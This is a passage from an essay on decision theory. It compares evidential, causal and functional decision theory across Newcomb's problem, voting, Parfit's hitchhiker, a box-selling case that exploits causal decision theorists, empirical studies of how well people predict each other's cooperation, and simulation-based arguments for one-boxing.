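A player may also know something about his or her own leanings, and the tickle defence suggests that this knowledge would screen off the correlation between the players. Ahmed answers that the players may share a chancy way of deliberating as well as any initial inclination. Neither can know where this deliberation will lead without finishing it, so the decision remains evidence about the other player. Neal accepts this, though he finds it odd coming from Ahmed, who rejected the same idea about the smoking lesion.

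### Neal on the dilemma and on voting

Neal agrees with Lewis and Ahmed that EDT and CDT conflict here, but he thinks the dilemma resembles his impersonal Newcomb problem more than the standard one. He imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1 million. Each then discovers she can cancel the other's payment and pay herself $1,000. If Sue is a fair replica of Alice, she is as good a replica of any other embezzler of her type, so her choice isn't a prediction about Alice in particular.

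He then considers embezzlers paired at random from one population. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. Cooperators can do better only if there are several groups that cooperate at different rates and each person meets someone from their own group. If there are two groups of equal size, one with 80 percent cooperators and the other with 20 percent, cooperators average $680,000 and defectors $321,000, although defectors are $1,000 ahead within each group. As with the group predictor, the cooperators' advantage comes from the group they belong to, which they can't choose.

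Neal admits to some discomfort that two people who both follow CDT leave with $1,000 each when they could have had $1 million each. He attributes this discomfort to morality. The standard assumptions require players who care nothing for each other, for their reputations or for anyone they rob, and he thinks people who object to defecting are really objecting to those assumptions. This explanation is plausible for strangers from a large population but less convincing for near-perfect replicas, such as the twins in one of Nozick's examples, because each twin can be almost certain that the other will make the same choice.

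Voting is an even closer match for the impersonal problem. A single vote almost never decides a large election, and voting takes time. Altruistic voters still have a good reason to vote, because a larger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the result but increases the total benefit if it does. Neal therefore considers purely selfish voters, in a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible voters vote yes. Ahmed had suggested that such people might vote because their decision is a sign that others who share their views will vote too.

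The required accuracy depends on how much the voter wants the referendum to pass. Let B be the value of winning and c the trouble of voting. If we ignore the chance of casting the deciding vote, EDT recommends voting when the probability of winning is more than c/B higher given that the person votes than given that he or she stays at home. For someone with a uniform prior over the share of yes votes, the two probabilities are 75 and 25 percent, so EDT recommends voting if winning is worth more than twice the trouble. For someone whose knowledge is equivalent to having observed 1,000 people, evenly split, the difference is only about 2.5 percentage points, so winning has to be worth about 40 times the trouble. CDT recommends staying at home in both cases.

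Many people approve of voting, which may make EDT's advice look better than it is. Neal's second example removes this advantage. A voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and supports the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people support the conservative. The voter believes that conscientious people decide whether to vote in similar ways, and that other people decide differently. Voting would then suggest high turnout among conscientious people, which is bad news for the liberal candidate, so EDT recommends staying at home even if voting is no inconvenience. CDT would recommend voting if the inconvenience were small enough. This seems a stronger objection to EDT than the referendum, because the voter would withhold a vote from the preferred candidate to avoid a bad sign.

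### The driver in the desert

Unlike the other prisoner, the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has to form an opinion about the chooser. The case is named after a 1984 example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The chooser is a traveller stranded in the desert with no cash. A passing driver will take the traveller to town only if he expects to be paid on arrival. The driver is a good judge of character, and the traveller cares only about surviving and keeping the money.

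Let L be the value of the rescue to the traveller, C the payment and q the probability that the driver judges correctly, whichever kind of traveller he meets. The driver rescues a traveller who is disposed to pay with probability q, and that traveller then pays, so this disposition is worth q(L − C). He rescues a traveller who is disposed to cheat only when he makes a mistake, so that disposition is worth (1 − q)L. Being disposed to pay is better when

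(2q − 1)L > qC

q must exceed 0.526 if the rescue is worth ten times the payment, and 0.667 if it is worth only twice the payment. The corresponding thresholds in Newcomb's problem are higher, at 0.55 and 0.75, because a one-boxer gives up the thousand even when the opaque box is empty, whereas the traveller pays only after a rescue.

Suppose the payment is $1,000, the rescue is worth $10,000 and the driver is right 80 percent of the time. Travellers who are disposed to pay average $7,200, and those disposed to refuse average $2,000. But once a traveller is in town, paying leaves him with $9,000 and refusing leaves him with $10,000. FDT recommends paying, while CDT and EDT recommend refusing. CDT does so because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and EDT does so because the traveller already knows the driver stopped, so paying gives him no new evidence about it.

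*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) lists this case alongside a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In both, a follower of EDT would pay beforehand to be bound to an act that EDT will later reject. CDT has the same trouble with the ordinary Newcomb problem.

The formula shows which kind of traveller it is better to be when the driver arrives. As with Newcomb's predictor, even a follower of CDT has a reason to become that kind of traveller before then. Whether this makes it rational to pay in town is a separate question. Some philosophers think it does. David Gauthier, for example, argued that people facing problems like Newcomb's should evaluate whole plans instead of single decisions, and the best plan here includes paying.

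The driver's accuracy doesn't seem able to settle this disagreement. A driver who is right 80 percent of the time rescues one cheat in five. That cheat has no selfish reason to pay just because most others are still in the desert. A traveller who sincerely meant to pay but is now having second thoughts would also gain $1,000 by refusing. Most people would say he should keep his promise, but that is a moral reason, and the example leaves moral reasons out. A traveller who cared about honesty would lose less than C by paying, or nothing at all, and his case would not be puzzling.

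### How well people read each other

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, the AI researcher Nate Soares claims that people put each other in the traveller's position all the time. They form first impressions in moments, read facial expressions that nobody fully controls, and get to know each other before hiring or sharing a house. In one of his examples, a family decides whether to let a stranger whose car has broken down on a wet night into their farmhouse. Soares says the impressions don't have to be accurate, only correlated with what the person will eventually do.

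Psychologists have measured how strong the correlation is. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, students who had never met talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and afterwards guessed each other's choices. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of that experiment and two others, by Brosig and by Reed and colleagues. They measured skill with an odds ratio, found by dividing the odds of guessing "cooperate" about someone who cooperates by the odds of guessing it about someone who defects. The combined odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57, where 1 would mean no skill.

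If people recognized cooperators and defectors with the same accuracy q, the odds ratio would be (q/(1 − q))². An odds ratio of 2.19 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.60, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.65. The table shows the same conversion for the four studies whose odds ratios Sparks and colleagues calculated themselves. Payoffs are in the order t, w, p, s.

| Study | Payoffs | Odds ratio | Equivalent accuracy | Break-even chance of a match under EDT |
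|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 40, 24, 8, −8 | 2.58 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| The same, second study | 4, 2.25, 1.5, 0 | 2.19 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| The same, third study | 4, 2.25, 1.5, 0 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The last column matters if a partner acts on her guess, cooperating when she expects cooperation and defecting otherwise. The chance that both players make the same choice then equals her accuracy, which in all four studies is too low for EDT to favor cooperating. A follower of EDT who knew these figures and had no other reason to expect matching choices would therefore defect.

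The 0.60 figure is rough. The studies disagreed more than chance would explain. The first of the three new ones found no predictive skill, perhaps because people talked in larger groups. In the third, players knew that their partners would learn what they had done, and without that study the combined odds ratio falls to 1.99. The analysis also left out people who announced that they would defect. Their partners always guessed correctly, so including them would raise the figure.

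People also guessed "cooperate" too often, so they recognized cooperators more accurately than defectors. With an odds ratio of 2.19, someone who recognizes 80 percent of cooperators recognizes only about 35 percent of defectors, and a + b − 1 is 0.15 instead of the 0.19 that equal accuracy would give.

This skill may disappear when nobody has a game in mind. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students correctly guessed 109 of the 206 choices their partners made towards them, when chance would have produced about 108. Because 66 percent of all choices were to cooperate, guessing "cooperate" every time would have been more accurate. But the study is too small to rule out a slight ability. With 206 guesses, the margin of error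 is about plus or minus seven percentage points, while a predictor needs to beat chance by only 0.05 percentage points with Lewis's prizes.

Manson and colleagues also found that 177 of 204 guesses, or 87 percent, matched the guesser's own choice toward the same partner. We would expect this if people treat their own choice as evidence about others. In this game, the chance of a match had to be 75 percent for such reasoning to support cooperation. But people could equally be cooperating with those they expect to cooperate. The students also chose before they guessed, so some defectors may have expected their partners to defect to avoid feeling like cheats.

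An accuracy of 0.60 would make EDT and CDT disagree in a Newcomb problem whenever the larger prize was a little over five times the smaller. At that accuracy, it would also be better to be a traveller who pays whenever the rescue was worth more than about three times the payment, or about five times if the driver shared people's habit of expecting too much cooperation. Jobs, loans and friendships could easily meet these conditions, so in this sense Soares's claim is believable, at least where people know what they are judging each other for.

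The essay's example of a job interview requires far less accuracy. A candidate with a confident manner gets a job worth $100,000 however he behaves. A candidate with a shy manner gets nothing if he acts timidly, and if he acts boldly the interviewers laugh at him, which he values at −$10. People who are going to be bold tend to look confident. EDT recommends boldness if manner matches behaviour more than 50.0025 percent of the time.

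But the two theories don't disagree just because someone is easy to read. A candidate who resolves in the waiting room to be bold will look more confident as a result, so CDT recommends the resolution too, as the essay acknowledges. As with a machine that reads decisions from the brain, the theories disagree only when the person can no longer influence the impression and doesn't know what it is. Soares uses "Newcomblike" more broadly, for any situation in which other people know something about how a person decides and act on it. Such situations probably are the norm, but the experiments don't show how often EDT and CDT would disagree in them.

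### A seller who profits from causal decision theory

In all the cases so far, followers of CDT can say they did as well as they could in their situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed a case in which followers of CDT choose a deal that loses money on average, though they could have declined it. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

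Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25 percent chance of containing the $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. He loses 25 cents on average by buying it, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

A follower of CDT uses the probabilities he assigned to the seller's possible predictions before taking his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be one half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so CDT recommends buying a box, with an apparent profit of at least 50 cents.

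Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Foreseeing this doesn't help him. Whichever box he is inclined to buy, the other looks better, as with the two cities in Death in Damascus. If he ends up equally inclined to buy either box, he gives each a 50 percent chance of being full and still expects to make 50 cents.

If the seller's accuracy is r, the buyer's average profit is 3(1 − r) − 1 dollars. He gains 20 cents at an accuracy of 0.6, breaks even at two thirds and loses a dollar when the seller is never wrong. EDT recommends buying only when the accuracy is below two thirds, while CDT recommends buying at every level of accuracy. A follower of CDT therefore loses money on average when the accuracy is above two thirds, whereas in Newcomb's problem he never ends up worse off than if he had refused to play, however accurate the predictor is.

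A less accurate seller can still profit by changing the prize. CDT recommends buying as long as the prize is over $2, and the seller profits on average as long as it is under 1/(1 − r) dollars. At an accuracy of 0.6, any prize between $2 and $2.50 works. With a prize of $2.20, the buyer expects to gain at least 10 cents but loses 12 cents on average. Any accuracy above one half is therefore enough for the seller to profit, and people are often that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

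They also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers, but he cannot commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday.

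Defenders of CDT can reply that the buyer should toss a coin, since a seller who can't foresee the toss will be right only half the time. If the seller had filled one of the boxes, the buyer would then make an average profit of 50 cents. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the box that looks better, so it permits the toss without requiring it. The seller can also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if she sees a coin. The buyer would then lose money by tossing it, so a follower of CDT would go back to choosing a box directly. And some buyers have no coin to toss. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

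Another response is to add a test like Jeffrey's to CDT, requiring that an act still look best to someone who has decided on it. No act passes this test in the seller case if the buyer has no coin to flip. A buyer who knows he will take the first box would prefer the second, and a buyer who knows he will refuse thinks both boxes are probably full, so he would rather buy one.

A defender could instead have the buyer follow whatever policy he would have committed to before the first decision. He would then refuse Monday's offer, because refusing everything is better than paying 20 cents. This change makes no difference to the original offer, which involves only one decision. It also has strange effects in other problems. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. His policy dates from Thursday,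 when he could still influence the prediction, so he should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, his policy would date from Saturday, so he should take both.

Perhaps the most promising repair to CDT lets the buyer consider a range of probabilities for each box instead of a single one. The range would include some probabilities on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is, and he would judge each purchase by the probabilities least favourable to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that such a buyer would buy neither box from the seller but would still take both in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better on any probabilities. They nevertheless regard the offer as a devastating counterexample to CDT in its usual form, and that seems right for any version that lets the buyer ignore how predictable he is. Under the repaired version, he has to consider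 his predictability to set the range. If the seller's accuracy is r and the least favourable probability that a box is full is 1 − r, the buyer refuses once r passes two thirds, as EDT recommends.

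## A predictor that is almost never wrong

Strangers who talk for half an hour before a game predict each other's choices with an accuracy of about 0.60. Nozick considered it crucial to Newcomb's problem that the predictor be almost certain to be right. He presumed that if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". Neal doubts that people behave this way, and Naito and Shirado's experiments support him.

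Many philosophers who give the predictor a figure choose one well short of certainty. Neal finds 90 percent in work by Gallow, Arntzenius and Ahmed, and Ahmed describes his 90 percent predictor as highly accurate. Ahmed and Huw Price use 95 percent when they argue that one-boxing has a better average return than two-boxing, but Neal points out that their argument works equally well at 51 percent. With the standard prizes, EDT gives these expected values:

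| Reliability | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 0.9999 | $999,900 | $1,100 | $998,800 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in every row, so neither theory's recommendation changes as accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.99. A follower of EDT would take both boxes at 0.6 only if $1,000 were worth at least about a third as much to them as $1,000,000.

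Near-certainty may still change how one-boxing feels. A one-boxer's chance of leaving with nothing is 40 percent when the predictor's accuracy is 0.6, and one in ten thousand when it is 0.9999. Neal imagines a predictor that correctly predicts 20 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. The chance of getting the million is then 20 percent for one-boxers and 10 percent for two-boxers, so EDT values one-boxing at $200,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. But a one-boxer must give up the thousand while believing that the opaque box is probably empty, and Neal wonders whether supposed followers of EDT would really do so.

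### Giving weight to both theories

Nozick later proposed a rule under which the predictor's accuracy matters by degrees. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he suggested that a person should weight each act's causal and evidential expected values, add them, and choose the act with the highest total. (He also included a term for what an act symbolizes, which makes no difference here.) He had noticed that people's choices depend on how much is in the transparent box. Someone who takes both boxes when the transparent one holds $1,000 might leave it behind if it held $1, and a one-boxer might take both if it held $900,000.

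To see what this implies about accuracy, let w be the weight on evidential value and 1 − w the weight on causal value. One-boxing is ahead by (2R − 1)M − K on the evidential side and behind by K on the causal side. Its weighted advantage is

w[(2R − 1)M − K] − (1 − w)K = w(2R − 1)M − K

so the person takes one box when

w(2R − 1) > K/M

Suppose the prizes are standard and someone would take both boxes at a reliability of 0.6 but only one at 0.99. The first choice requires w below 0.005, and the second requires w above about 0.00102, so this person gives causal value more than 99.5 percent of the weight. Someone who weighted causal and evidential value equally would switch to one box at a reliability of 0.501.

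The formula also gives the largest sum a person would leave behind, w(2R − 1)M. If w is 0.003, that sum is $600 at a reliability of 0.6, $2,940 at 0.99 and $3,000 at 1. The willingness to one-box grows steadily with accuracy and doesn't jump as the predictor becomes perfect.

Nozick's guess about 0.6 fits his own weighted rule only if nearly everybody gives evidential value a weight w below 0.005, and Shafir and Tversky's experiment suggests otherwise. In that experiment, the smaller prize was 8 percent of the larger one, and a + b − 1 was 0.75. A participant who believed those figures and followed the rule would take one box only if w exceeded 0.107, more than twenty times the 0.005 limit. Since 65 percent took one box, either many people give evidential value far more weight than Nozick's guess implies or they weren't following the rule.

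The rule is attractive to anyone who isn't sure which theory is right. But a convinced follower of CDT thinks evidential value has no bearing on the choice and would set w at zero. The rule also treats a dollar of evidential value as comparable to a dollar of causal value, which neither theory supports. Because the prizes are so unequal, that comparison largely determines the result. A two-boxer who gave EDT a weight of 1 percent would have to take one box at any reliability above 0.55.

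### Is certainty special?

Some people would take one box only if the predictor were perfect. The economist Scott Sumner took this view in a 2016 Econlib post. Against a skilled psychologist who is right 99.999 percent of the time, he would take both boxes, because the choice doesn't affect the contents of the opaque one. If the predictor were 100 percent accurate, he would take one box, because he thinks the choice would then cause the earlier prediction. A reader replied that at 99.999 percent the expected payoffs are $999,990 for one box and $1,010 for both. Sumner answered that he would need a causal connection, not just a correlation.

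Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to treat a predictor differently because it is infallible, meaning that the chooser is certain its prediction is in fact correct. He grants that the distinction is intuitively attractive but attributes this to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

The illusion is probably the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to value the step from almost certain to certain more than an equal step elsewhere. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* cites the 1953 paper in which the economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example. Many people prefer a sure $500,000 to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $500,000, a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Removing an 89 percent chance of $500,000 from both options leaves a choice between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance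 of $2.5 million, and many of the same people then prefer the larger prize. Both options have changed in the same way, so no assignment of utilities to the sums can justify the switch. An extra 1 percent chance of nothing seems to matter more when the alternative is a sure thing.

A lottery shows why switching only at certainty looks irrational as well as psychologically odd. Suppose there are 100,000 tickets. One sends the chooser to a predictor that is sure to be wrong, and the rest send her to a predictor that is sure to be right. Following Sumner's rule, she would take one box if she knew she had one of the 99,999 ordinary tickets. If she doesn't know which ticket she has, the prediction is right with probability 0.99999, so under the same rule she takes both boxes. The possibility of holding the odd ticket reverses her choice, although it adds only about $10 to the expected value of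 two-boxing.

Sumner could reply that his rule is about causation. He thinks that with an ordinary ticket the choice would cause the prediction, so someone who almost certainly holds such a ticket should take one box, while someone facing a psychologist should not. This position is consistent, but it makes the causal connection the reason for one-boxing, so certainty no longer matters in itself.

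The usual opposing argument is that certainty removes two of the four outcomes. *Newcomb's paradox*, an encyclopedia article, explains that if the predictor can't be wrong, the chooser can ignore the possibilities of getting nothing and getting $1,001,000. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the choice looks easy.

Removing those outcomes matters very little to a follower of EDT. At a reliability of 0.99999, they lower the value of one-boxing by $10 and raise the value of two-boxing by $10, so removing them adds only $20 to one-boxing's lead of almost $999,000. Rare errors would matter more if they were fatal, as in a puzzle called Bomb.

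For a follower of CDT, the right choice depends on the kind of infallibility the predictor has. Infallibility in Ahmed's sense guarantees that the prediction matches what the chooser actually does. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction would have matched if the chooser had done something else, so even a one-boxer who is sure of the million could have done better by taking both boxes. A stronger kind of infallibility would guarantee this too, by making the contents of the box depend on the choice. CDT then recommends taking one box because the choice has an effect, as in the cases where a chooser suspects a trapdoor.

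The smoking lesion case can be used to test the argument about removed outcomes. Suppose the lesion still causes both smoking and cancer, but the correlation is perfect, so that everyone who smokes gets cancer and nobody else does. The argument would then imply that people should give up smoking. If one smoker in 100,000 escaped cancer, the argument would no longer apply, and they could resume smoking. In both cases the lesion is present or absent before they decide, so it's hard to see why a single exception should make such a difference.

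*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* separates the question of causation from the choice of boxes. In one of its variants, choosers write a program in advance that takes one box if choices can affect the past and both boxes if they can't. One-boxers and two-boxers would write the same program. When the predictor is perfect, they disagree about whether their choices can affect the past.

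A rule that applies only at certainty would also never apply to a real person. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis because he doesn't see how one could exist, or how a chooser could be certain of having met one. Under the rule of succession, even two million correct predictions in a row leave about a one in two million chance that the next will be wrong.

### How anyone could predict this well

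In the comments on his Econlib post, Sumner added that the problem is under-described because nobody says how the predictor makes its predictions. If it relied on genetics, he would take both boxes and hope to be one of the rare exceptions. If it read minds, he would try to commit mentally to taking one box beforehand.

Neal believes that a predictor could achieve a reliability as high as 0.9999 only by using knowledge of how brains work to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail. A predictor that sorts people into groups can improve by using more traits. But if the traits include the strengths of individual connections between brain cells, every chooser is unlike anyone the predictor has seen before, and statistics about other people stop being useful. The simulation would have to include the room as well as the chooser, because a choice might depend on whether an old memory happens to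 surface or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

The simulation has to finish before the real chooser starts deliberating, so it must run faster than real time. Neal mentions slowing the chooser down in a strong gravitational field as a wildly impractical alternative. A perfect simulation would be possible in principle if the world obeyed classical physics. In quantum physics, the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state exactly, and so rules out a perfect copy of a person. A rougher copy might still make the same choice nearly every time if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but no one knows whether it does. Neal suspects that a simulation could closely resemble the chooser but, for some people, would have a substantial chance of choosing differently.

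Aaronson had reached a similar view through the example of a chooser who counts the letters in childhood memories. He defines "you" as anything that is enough to predict your behaviour, so a good enough predictor contains a copy of you by definition.

A definition can't show that every accurate predictor runs a simulation, as some of Aaronson's readers objected. One wrote that the predictor only has to forecast which box a person will take, and that a small part of the brain might be enough. The same reader added that if the argument became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether the chooser knew and accepted it. Another noted that people have limited computing power and can't really base a choice on just any memory.

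These are good objections to the claim that high accuracy always requires simulation. A predictor that examined only people with long-held, published opinions about Newcomb's problem might be right nearly every time just by reading what they had written. But those opinions would screen off the choice from the prediction, as Yudkowsky's essays would for him, so EDT and CDT would agree on taking both boxes. Neal's claim is much more plausible for people who are still undecided after the predictor has filled the box, and they are the people for whom EDT and CDT are most likely to conflict.

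### Taking one box because you may be the simulation

Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and have the same thoughts as the person. Someone deliberating about the boxes could not tell whether they were the real chooser or the simulation. Aaronson observes that pinching yourself doesn't help, because the simulation does the same and feels the same pinch.

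A real chooser's decision determines which boxes he or she takes, while a simulated chooser's decision determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box.

| | You are the real chooser | You are the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of taking one box instead of both on the real chooser's winnings | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

If the chooser gives each possibility a credence of one half, CDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at

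½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, without appealing to backward causation. EDT also recommends this, with an advantage of $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, that is about twice the advantage under CDT, because EDT also counts the choice as evidence of what the other version of the chooser does.

The credence of one half isn't essential. If s is the chooser's credence in being the simulation, CDT recommends one box when

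sM > (1 − s)K

With the standard prizes, s only has to exceed 1 in 1,001. If the larger prize were ten times the smaller, s would have to exceed 1 in 11.

R doesn't appear in this condition because the predictor always follows the simulation's choice. Neal mentions a version in which the simulation is excellent but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the simulation always matches the real chooser, the predictor's reliability R is then the chance that the assistant fills the box correctly, and a simulation that takes one box raises the chance of the million by 2R − 1. At a credence of one half, CDT recommends one-boxing when 2R − 1 > K/M. EDT recommends one-boxing under the same condition, so in this version both theories require a reliability above 0.5005.

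### Why the simulation should care

These calculations assume that a simulated chooser cares how much money the real one receives. The simulation gets nothing, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it decides. Neal accepts that a chooser who, if simulated, would not care about the real person should decide as if certain of being real. EDT and CDT would then disagree as usual.

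He finds such indifference bizarre, because the two have almost identical thoughts and neither knows which one it is. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about anyone very similar, would have no reason to care about their own future.

This is a reasonable description of how most people would feel, but it adds an assumption to the problem. Neal's own conditions for a Newcomb problem require that choosers care only about the money they obtain and have no motive to affect what another participant receives. He also accepts players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who care nothing for each other. However, his argument needs only very slight concern for the real chooser. At a credence of one half, a simulation only has to value a dollar for the real chooser at more than a tenth of a cent of its own.

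Neal admits that the set-up may break another of his conditions. Choosers in a standard Newcomb problem know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but someone who might be a simulation doesn't know this. If the condition must hold strictly, he thinks a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. He also sets aside the possibility that there is no real chooser and no money, though he says this would be a major worry in reality.

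A follower of CDT who is unsure whether their choice affects the boxes' contents may be unable to settle on an answer. In Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the chooser doesn't know whether the predictor has already acted or will wait to see the choice. A second, highly reliable predictor has predicted that either the chooser will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or the chooser will take one box after the first predictor has acted. Someone inclined to take both boxes should therefore think the choice will determine the contents, which is a reason to take one, but someone inclined to take one should think the contents are already fixed, which is a reason to take both. Neal's version avoids this instability because neither choice is evidence about whether the chooser is real.

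### If the simulation is not conscious

Some philosophers reject functionalism and think a simulation of a brain could be a "zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. On this view, you know you are not the simulation because you know you are conscious. Neal says he would then treat the simulation like a predictor that sorts people into groups, and take both boxes.

Relying on this knowledge is somewhat uncomfortable, because the zombie would go through the same steps, conclude that it was conscious and therefore real, and take both boxes. The predictor would then leave the real box empty. But a follower of CDT who is certain of being real can't change that, since the zombie has already chosen, and taking both boxes still brings in an extra thousand.

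Few people can be certain that the simulation isn't conscious, and even a little doubt is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. Let f be the chooser's credence that the simulation is conscious, and suppose that, if it is, the chooser has an even chance of being it. The chooser's credence in being the simulation is then f/2, and CDT recommends one-boxing when f exceeds about 0.2 percent. For someone who is 99 percent sure that simulations have no experience, f is 1 percent, so CDT still recommends one-boxing.

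It is also unclear how to count minds. Neal raises this problem for artificial choosers, which a predictor could copy exactly because they run on digital computers. He isn't sure whether two computers running the same program with the same inputs would be two conscious beings or one. He also asks whether a single computer that does every operation twice, to catch errors, would contain two. These puzzles make a credence of exactly one half hard to defend, but CDT's advice would change only if the credence fell below 1 in 1,001.

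FDT recommends one-boxing whether or not the simulation has experiences. The simulation and the real chooser compute the same decision procedure, so an FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of both.

Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing when R is near 1 doesn't support EDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing against any predictor that could be so accurate. He is right that such a predictor can't show which theory is better. His argument explains less about why people find one-boxing tempting, since most of them have probably never wondered whether they are simulations. A philosopher can also stipulate a nearly perfect predictor that runs no simulation, even if nobody could build it, and the two theories would then disagree about whether to one-box.

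### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect could run several and go with the majority result. Neal works through a case with three simulations. The chooser knows the method and can take one box with some probability p, using a coin, dice or some mental procedure. Each simulation uses the same p but gets its own random result.

The probability q that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

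q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real chooser's average winnings are

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

These winnings are highest when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. If only one of the three simulations takes both boxes, the predictor still fills the box because it follows the majority. A real chooser who takes both boxes gets an extra thousand. If there were only one simulation, taking both boxes in it would lose the million, so the best p would be 1.

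The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents, and it grows as the prizes become more equal. If the larger prize were $10,000, the best p would be about 0.983 and the gain about $8.43.

A chooser reaches the same p from the inside. There are three simulations and one real person, so the chance of being real is one quarter. Taking one box then costs $1,000. The chance of being a simulation is three quarters, and a simulation's choice affects the prediction only if the other two split, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected cost and benefit balance when

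¼ × $1,000 = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

which gives 0.99983 again. EDT and CDT agree about this, on the assumption that the chooser's evidence about the other versions comes from the probability p and not from how the coin lands. Neal isn't interested in the eight cents for their own sake. He uses them to argue against treating the real and simulated choosers as one person who must always choose the same way, an idea he thinks lies behind some arguments for one-boxing. If they were one person, a mixture of choices could never beat the best single choice.

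### People who could go either way

A predictor's accuracy also depends on the prizes. Almost everyone would leave the transparent box behind if it held one cent, and nearly everyone would take both boxes if it held $100 million. Most people have some amount in between at which they would switch, and near that amount a passing distraction or a random event in the brain can determine their choice. A predictor could be almost perfect when the transparent box holds $1,000 and do no better than chance with the same person when it holds $2,000.

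Suppose a woman's switching point varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with a mean of $2,000 and a standard deviation of $200. The predictor knows the mean but can't foresee the variation, so it predicts one-boxing whenever the transparent box holds less than $2,000.

| Amount in the transparent box | How often the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | About once in 3.5 million |
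| $1,600 | 2.3% |
| $1,900 | 31% |
| $2,000 | 50%, whichever choice it predicts |

People near their switching points limit how accurate any predictor can be. If a predictor is right about only half of them and never wrong about anyone else, it can reach a reliability of 0.9999 only if they make up no more than one in 5,000 choosers. Convinced followers of EDT or CDT are easy to predict when $1,000 is at stake. People who find both arguments persuasive are harder to predict, such as someone who weights the two theories as Nozick proposed and has a w close to 0.001.

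A predictor may also be highly accurate because people are steady, even if it cannot detect their changes of mind. With $1,000 in the transparent box, the woman takes one box on all but one occasion in 3.5 million, and the predictor predicts one box every time. If she took both on a stray impulse, she would still find the million. Her a is 1 and her b is 0, so a + b − 1 is zero. If she knows her own habits, then before she chooses she can be nearly certain that the opaque box is full, and EDT recommends taking both.

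A follower of EDT therefore has more reason to one-box if he is unsure what he will do, because his choice can then still be evidence about the prediction. He is also the hardest kind of person to predict, and the predictor's record with steady people doesn't show how well it would do with him. But with the standard prizes, EDT would recommend one-boxing even if the predictor were right about undecided people only 51 percent of the time, whichever choice they made.

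## A predictor that knows only your nationality: the difficulty for functional decision theory

A follower of EDT takes one box against a predictor that is right 51 percent of the time, whether the predictor simulates people or sorts them into groups, as long as her choice is still evidence about the prediction. A follower of FDT also has to know how the predictor works, because she has a reason to take one box only if the prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure, and it is hard to tell which predictions do.

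### How the theory evaluates a choice

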